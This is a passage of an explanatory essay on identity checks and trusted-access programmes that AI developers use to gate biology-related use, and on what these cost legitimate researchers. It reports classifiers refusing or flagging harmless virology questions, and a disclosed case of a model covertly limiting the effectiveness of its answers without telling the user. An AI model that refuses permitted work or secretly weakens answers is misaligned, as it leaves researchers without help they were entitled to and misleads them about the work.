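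A shared register would make it harder for someone to return under the same name, and might reveal a project split among several companies. It would also spread mistakes. If Anthropic had listed the five scientists, they could have lost access to every major model, although the company never claimed that they meant harm. An AI developer may have no evidence beyond a research plan that worried its staff, whereas a bank can usually point to missing money or a false document.

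Developers could limit this damage by sharing only facts they can establish, such as a rented passport or a resold account, and not judgements about intent. A match in the register could then lead to a stricter check at the next company instead of an automatic refusal, and the user could appeal the entry. The register would be effective only against people who need a leading closed model. An attacker who can manage with a downloaded model would avoid it, and the next company able to check him might be a DNA supplier.

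## What the checks cost legitimate users

Scientists who rely on ChatGPT or Claude may face repeated identity checks, while attackers for whom a downloaded model is sufficient avoid them entirely. A virologist whose university has a contract with the developer may have to complete some paperwork, but one without that affiliation may lose access to the tool altogether.

### Researchers without the right institution

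On OpenAI's forum, several researchers with individual accounts have described how the restrictions affect them. In the thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan reports paying for a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one, so there is nobody to apply for Trusted Access. One blocked question was whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus replicates. An immunology doctoral student in the United States, whose department pays for an individual subscription, wrote that the restrictions affected half of the student's work. The thread's author worries about countries such as Brazil, where scientists already have less access to software and laboratory supplies.

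OpenAI has not confirmed these accounts, but they are consistent with its rules, which require an organisation to apply. The organisation must also confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, a named person who monitors access, and controls on insiders, such as dividing sensitive duties between people. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. If someone's use of the access breaches the terms, the organisation must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities to third parties, including legal fees.

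A university has lawyers and a compliance office to handle these requirements, but a start-up with three employees can hardly divide duties among them, and its promise to cover a large loss would be worth little to OpenAI.

OpenAI has made access easier for some small laboratories. Its *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access in October 2026. According to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a laboratory at a US university can apply through its lead researcher even if the university has no enterprise agreement. This would help the American student if the lead researcher applied, but not the virologist in Taiwan.

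Requiring biosafety certification as well could exclude more people. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes requiring it, or a similar assurance, for access to high-risk biological models. GovAI is concerned about accidents, including among hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that work outside the usual safety rules, but these groups are also the least likely to have a certificate. A cheap certification course open to people without an employer would reduce both the risk of accidents and the number of people excluded.

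### Document checks on Claude

Anthropic began checking some users' identity documents in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the company accepts physical government documents from most countries but rejects expired ones, student cards and temporary paper IDs. A person waiting for a replacement licence could therefore fail the check even if their temporary paper licence is valid. A refugee whose government won't renew her passport could also fail because the passport has expired.

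TechRadar reported early worries that Anthropic would store the data and use it for other purposes, which the company denied. The reaction grew in June, when Anthropic revised its privacy policy. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some users would have to submit an ID scan and a selfie. The policy also covers a template of the user's facial geometry. In a Hacker News discussion started by the user bathory, a commenter outside the United States wrote that the check was probably enough to make them stop using Claude.

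According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the policy applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and would let them appeal instead of losing their accounts. But the help page also lists reasons for a check that are unrelated to appeals. Techzine noted that the revised policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business subscriptions. The checks therefore fall mainly on people who pay for themselves, as many researchers without institutional accounts do.

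In October, people with Russian passports complained that Anthropic had suspended them after they completed the check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), drawing on the Russian news outlet Meduza, describes a paying subscriber who lived on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Users in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. One of them shared a message, supposedly from Anthropic, that cited "a large number of signals" of policy violations but did not identify any.

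Nobody has established that nationality was the reason for the suspensions. Anthropic had not publicly addressed the complaints, and its published guidance does not list Russian citizenship as grounds for suspension. People with Russian passports who passed the check would have had little reason to post about it. The suspended accounts may also have shown other signs of use from Russia, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to compare suspension rates for Russian and other passport holders with otherwise similar accounts.

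Banks have made similar decisions with more serious effects. Meduza (2025) reported that the online bank Revolut emailed Russian clients in the EU one night to ask for proof of residency, then froze many of their accounts within minutes. Some clients who tried to send the proof ran into technical problems and had no access to their money for days. Revolut could have avoided much of this by giving clients a deadline to send proof before freezing their accounts.

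### A legal name attached to a record of questions

Unlike a bank, which already knows its customers' names, an AI developer may know only a user's email address. Once it checks the user's passport, the developer can connect a legal identity to all its records of that user, which can include questions about an illness, a legal problem or an unpublished discovery.

Companies have repeatedly failed to protect data from identity checks. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into a customer service supplier and might have stolen photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The supplier used the photographs to review appeals about users' ages, a process similar to the appeals process that Anthropic described in June. In July 2025 the dating-safety app Tea disclosed the theft of about 13,000 selfies and photographs of IDs, which it had promised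 in its privacy policy to delete after verification. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, an identity verification company, had left an administrator's login exposed for over a year. AU10TIX said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the data.

None of these incidents involved Claude's checks. Persona keeps the ID and selfie images, while Anthropic has the conversations, so a thief who broke into only one company would not get both. The separation protects less against misuse within Anthropic, because its staff can open verification records through Persona when they need to, for example to review an appeal.

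The reason for an identity check can be as sensitive as the passport a user submits. If a developer checked people after flagging their biology-related activity, a leaked list of their names might make hundreds of harmless researchers look like suspects, whereas a list of everyone who verified at sign-up would show only that they used the service. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the reason for a check out of the identity record.

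Anthropic says it will not use verification data to train models or share it for marketing, but will disclose it if a valid legal process requires it. Linking a user's identity to their questions could help police investigate a suspected attacker, but it could also expose someone whose questions are illegal only because a government dislikes them. Russia has penalised deliberate searches for "extremist" material since September 2025. Index on Censorship's *Russia* describes how the messaging app MAX connects to a state profile that includes a citizen's passport, taxes and medical record. A journalist who has left Russia may have good reason not to attach her name to her research, even if the AI developer would refuse a request from Moscow.

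People may also avoid asking questions that could trigger a check. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell by at least a fifth after June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. This is only indirect evidence for AI models, because Wikipedia readers did not have to show identification and people may react differently to a company than to an intelligence agency. But it suggests that developers could underestimate the burden of identity checks. If ten million people have harmless biology questions and 2% of them don't ask because they want to avoid a check, the developer's figures on abandoned checks will miss those 200,000 people, since they never started one.

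### When the prompt follows a question

A user who is asked for her passport just after she asks about a virus will probably conclude that the developer found her question suspicious. She would have no reason to think this if everyone had to show a passport at sign-up.

The warnings that users quote vary in how directly they convey this. According to bede.im, Claude Opus 5.5 displayed a message that a more capable model had stronger safeguards, which could sometimes flag work related to biology research. This wording emphasizes the model rather than the user. In the May 2026 discussion *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, one user could ask about the virus itself, but questions about developing a vaccine triggered a flag. Another asked for a forecast of hantavirus in the United States and received a notice that safety filters had flagged the chat.

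Users then try to work out what triggered the warning. The Taiwanese virologist blamed the words "virus" and "replication", perhaps wrongly. A legitimate researcher who guesses like this may avoid asking useful questions, while an attacker can use the same warnings to find out what the classifier misses.

Hidden safeguards harm honest users more than visible refusals do, because a researcher who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build an experiment on it instead of looking for help elsewhere. According to Willison (2026), the system card released with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 disclosed that the model would recognise requests aimed at developing leading language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. After a public outcry, Anthropic apologised and made these safeguards visible. It told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined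 the classifiers.

Developers could make identity checks feel less accusatory by also checking some users at random. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million users, the detector flagged about 500,000 people. Checking another 500,000 at random would cost an additional $2.5 million, and only half of all checks would then follow a flag. The timing would also have to vary, because users checked right after asking about smallpox could still easily guess why. Anthropic already checks Claude users for several reasons, which makes the purpose of a check somewhat ambiguous, but the company doesn't publish how many checks are routine.

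### Research delayed and research made possible

Biologists object to more than the inconvenience of proving who they are. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, points out that scientists often need a tool's weights to train it further for their own problem, and its code to connect it to other software. An API provides neither. Most academic groups also struggle to pay for hosting and have no particular skill in deciding which applicants to trust.

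Restricted access to AlphaFold3 hindered scientific review of the model. When *Nature* published it in 2024 without its code, a group of researchers objected in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had not received the code. Users of the hosted version could submit only ten jobs a day and choose from a fixed set of small molecules, so outsiders could not test Google DeepMind's claims properly. The researchers also warned that scientists would waste time rebuilding the model, as they had with AlphaFold2. Google DeepMind later released the code.

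At a workshop in January 2025, several protein designers argued that a digital design is not a hazard until somebody makes it. Rivera accepts that designs currently need extensive laboratory testing, but expects better models to reduce this and considers it safer to catch a threat at the design stage. Even so, Rivera concluded in September 2025 that managed access to specialised design tools would probably obstruct legitimate science more than it improved security, because nobody had defined which capabilities were dangerous. This conclusion did not concern the general-purpose models that Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict.

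For those models, the evidence of lost work comes mostly from individual complaints. A diabetes researcher on OpenAI's forum wrote that GPT-6 Astra ran an extra check on every turn of the conversation and sometimes censored harmless requests. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) found that some companies' policies were slowing public access to AI agents that use biological tools, but this does not show how much research was lost to the delay. The loss can be small. After Opus 5.5 refused the question about clinical samples, the researchers at bede.im got answers from open models in under half an hour, for less than a dollar each. The loss would be far larger for researchers who had to switch models in the middle of a long project.

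Supporters reply that without checks, developers would withhold their strongest biology models from everyone. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that trusted access can give advanced capabilities to people who prevent and respond to biological threats. Biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu makes a similar case for sensitive data in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), saying that "legitimate researchers should have access" but that nobody should post the data for anonymous download.

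The argument that the access these checks provide justifies them is convincing for scientists who are admitted. Vetted life scientists can use Claude Mythos 5.2 for work that the public model blocks. But a researcher who cannot apply gains nothing, and a notice about Trusted Access is simply a refusal to them. A developer that makes this argument should therefore count the eligible scientists it cannot admit as well as those it approves.

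### Which remedies exist

| Remedy | Already in use | Still missing or only proposed for AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Anthropic reviews bans on request | A published deadline for its answer |
| Portable researcher credentials | A US health database accepts one approval for many projects | One credential that several AI developers accept |
| Proof of eligibility without a name | Some digital wallets can prove a user's age | Anonymous proof of a researcher's qualifications |
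| Short retention | Anthropic sets limits for verification data | A clear period on the page where it explains the checks |
| Error rates by group | Independent tests of face-matching products | Developers' own rates by nationality, document or region |

Appeals correct some mistakes. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals. These figures cover every kind of ban, so they don't measure how often identity checks go wrong. They also don't give the overall error rate for bans, since only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. If unappealed bans were wrong equally often, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. The real number is probably much lower, because spammers with thousands of accounts rarely appeal, although some legitimate users don't appeal either.

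A developer should face a consequence if it misses the deadline for replying to a user who has lost access. The proposed EU payment rules would give a bank 15 business days to refund a victim of impersonation or explain its refusal. An AI developer could have the same time to reply. If it missed the deadline, it would have to restore ordinary access but could keep dangerous capabilities closed. The developer should also tell the user whether the problem was an unreadable document, an unsupported location or a policy violation. These broad categories would help honest users without revealing much about the signals the developer uses to assess risk.

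The best model for a portable credential is All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health programme that links volunteers' genomes to their medical histories. According to Rivera, a researcher's institution signs a contract accepting responsibility for its users, and the researcher then takes training, passes an exam and agrees to a code of conduct. She must describe each new project but requests access only once. AI developers could accept the same credential, which would save her several applications. However, it would not help researchers without an institution, and someone whose credential was withdrawn by mistake could lose access everywhere.

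A lighter check could help researchers whose universities won't sign a contract. The University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes how applicants for free OpenAI workspaces verify their affiliation through the company SheerID and supply a recent preprint. These workspaces do not unlock restricted biology, and students can join only by invitation, but OpenAI could use similar evidence for intermediate access. The American doctoral student proposed similar yearly verification based on a background check, transcripts, grants and publications.

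Cryptography could remove the need to reveal a name. A university would sign a digital credential stating that a researcher works in an approved laboratory, and she would store it on her phone. The phone would send the developer a mathematical proof that she has a valid credential, without sending the credential itself. It could also give that developer the same pseudonym for her each time, so she could not open 50 accounts with one credential. Google added this kind of proof to its wallet in 2025 for verifying age, and by the end of 2026 EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets that let people share only selected details.

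An anonymous proof protects a researcher's privacy only if many people could have sent it. A proof that she works in an approved laboratory might fit thousands of researchers, while a proof that she works on orthopoxviruses in Iceland might fit only her. An anonymous proof also deters misuse less than a passport check does. The university could keep a sealed record linking her name to her pseudonym, to be opened only by court order, but this would restore some of the privacy risk along with some of the deterrence. Anthropic doesn't currently accept even an ordinary mobile driving licence.

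Short retention is easier to introduce. A developer could have the checking company delete the images within days and keep only the result and its date. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's help page, Persona had to delete data in line with Anthropic's retention limits. The current version doesn't mention deletion or give a retention period. If all images were deleted, the developer could no longer compare new applicants' faces with those of banned users. It could instead keep images only of people it bans, until their appeals and a fixed period have ended. Courts can also override a promise to delete, as one did in 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations for a copyright case.

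Error rates by group would show whether complaints like those from Russian passport holders reflect a wider problem. An overall rate that looks tolerable can hide a much higher rate for one group. For example, if a developer checks 10,000 legitimate users and wrongly rejects 5%, 200 of them might have passports from one country and fail 30% of the time, while the other 9,800 fail 4.5% of the time. Random checks would provide a fairer sample for this comparison than flagged accounts alone, but the developer would still have to investigate the rejections to find out which were mistakes.
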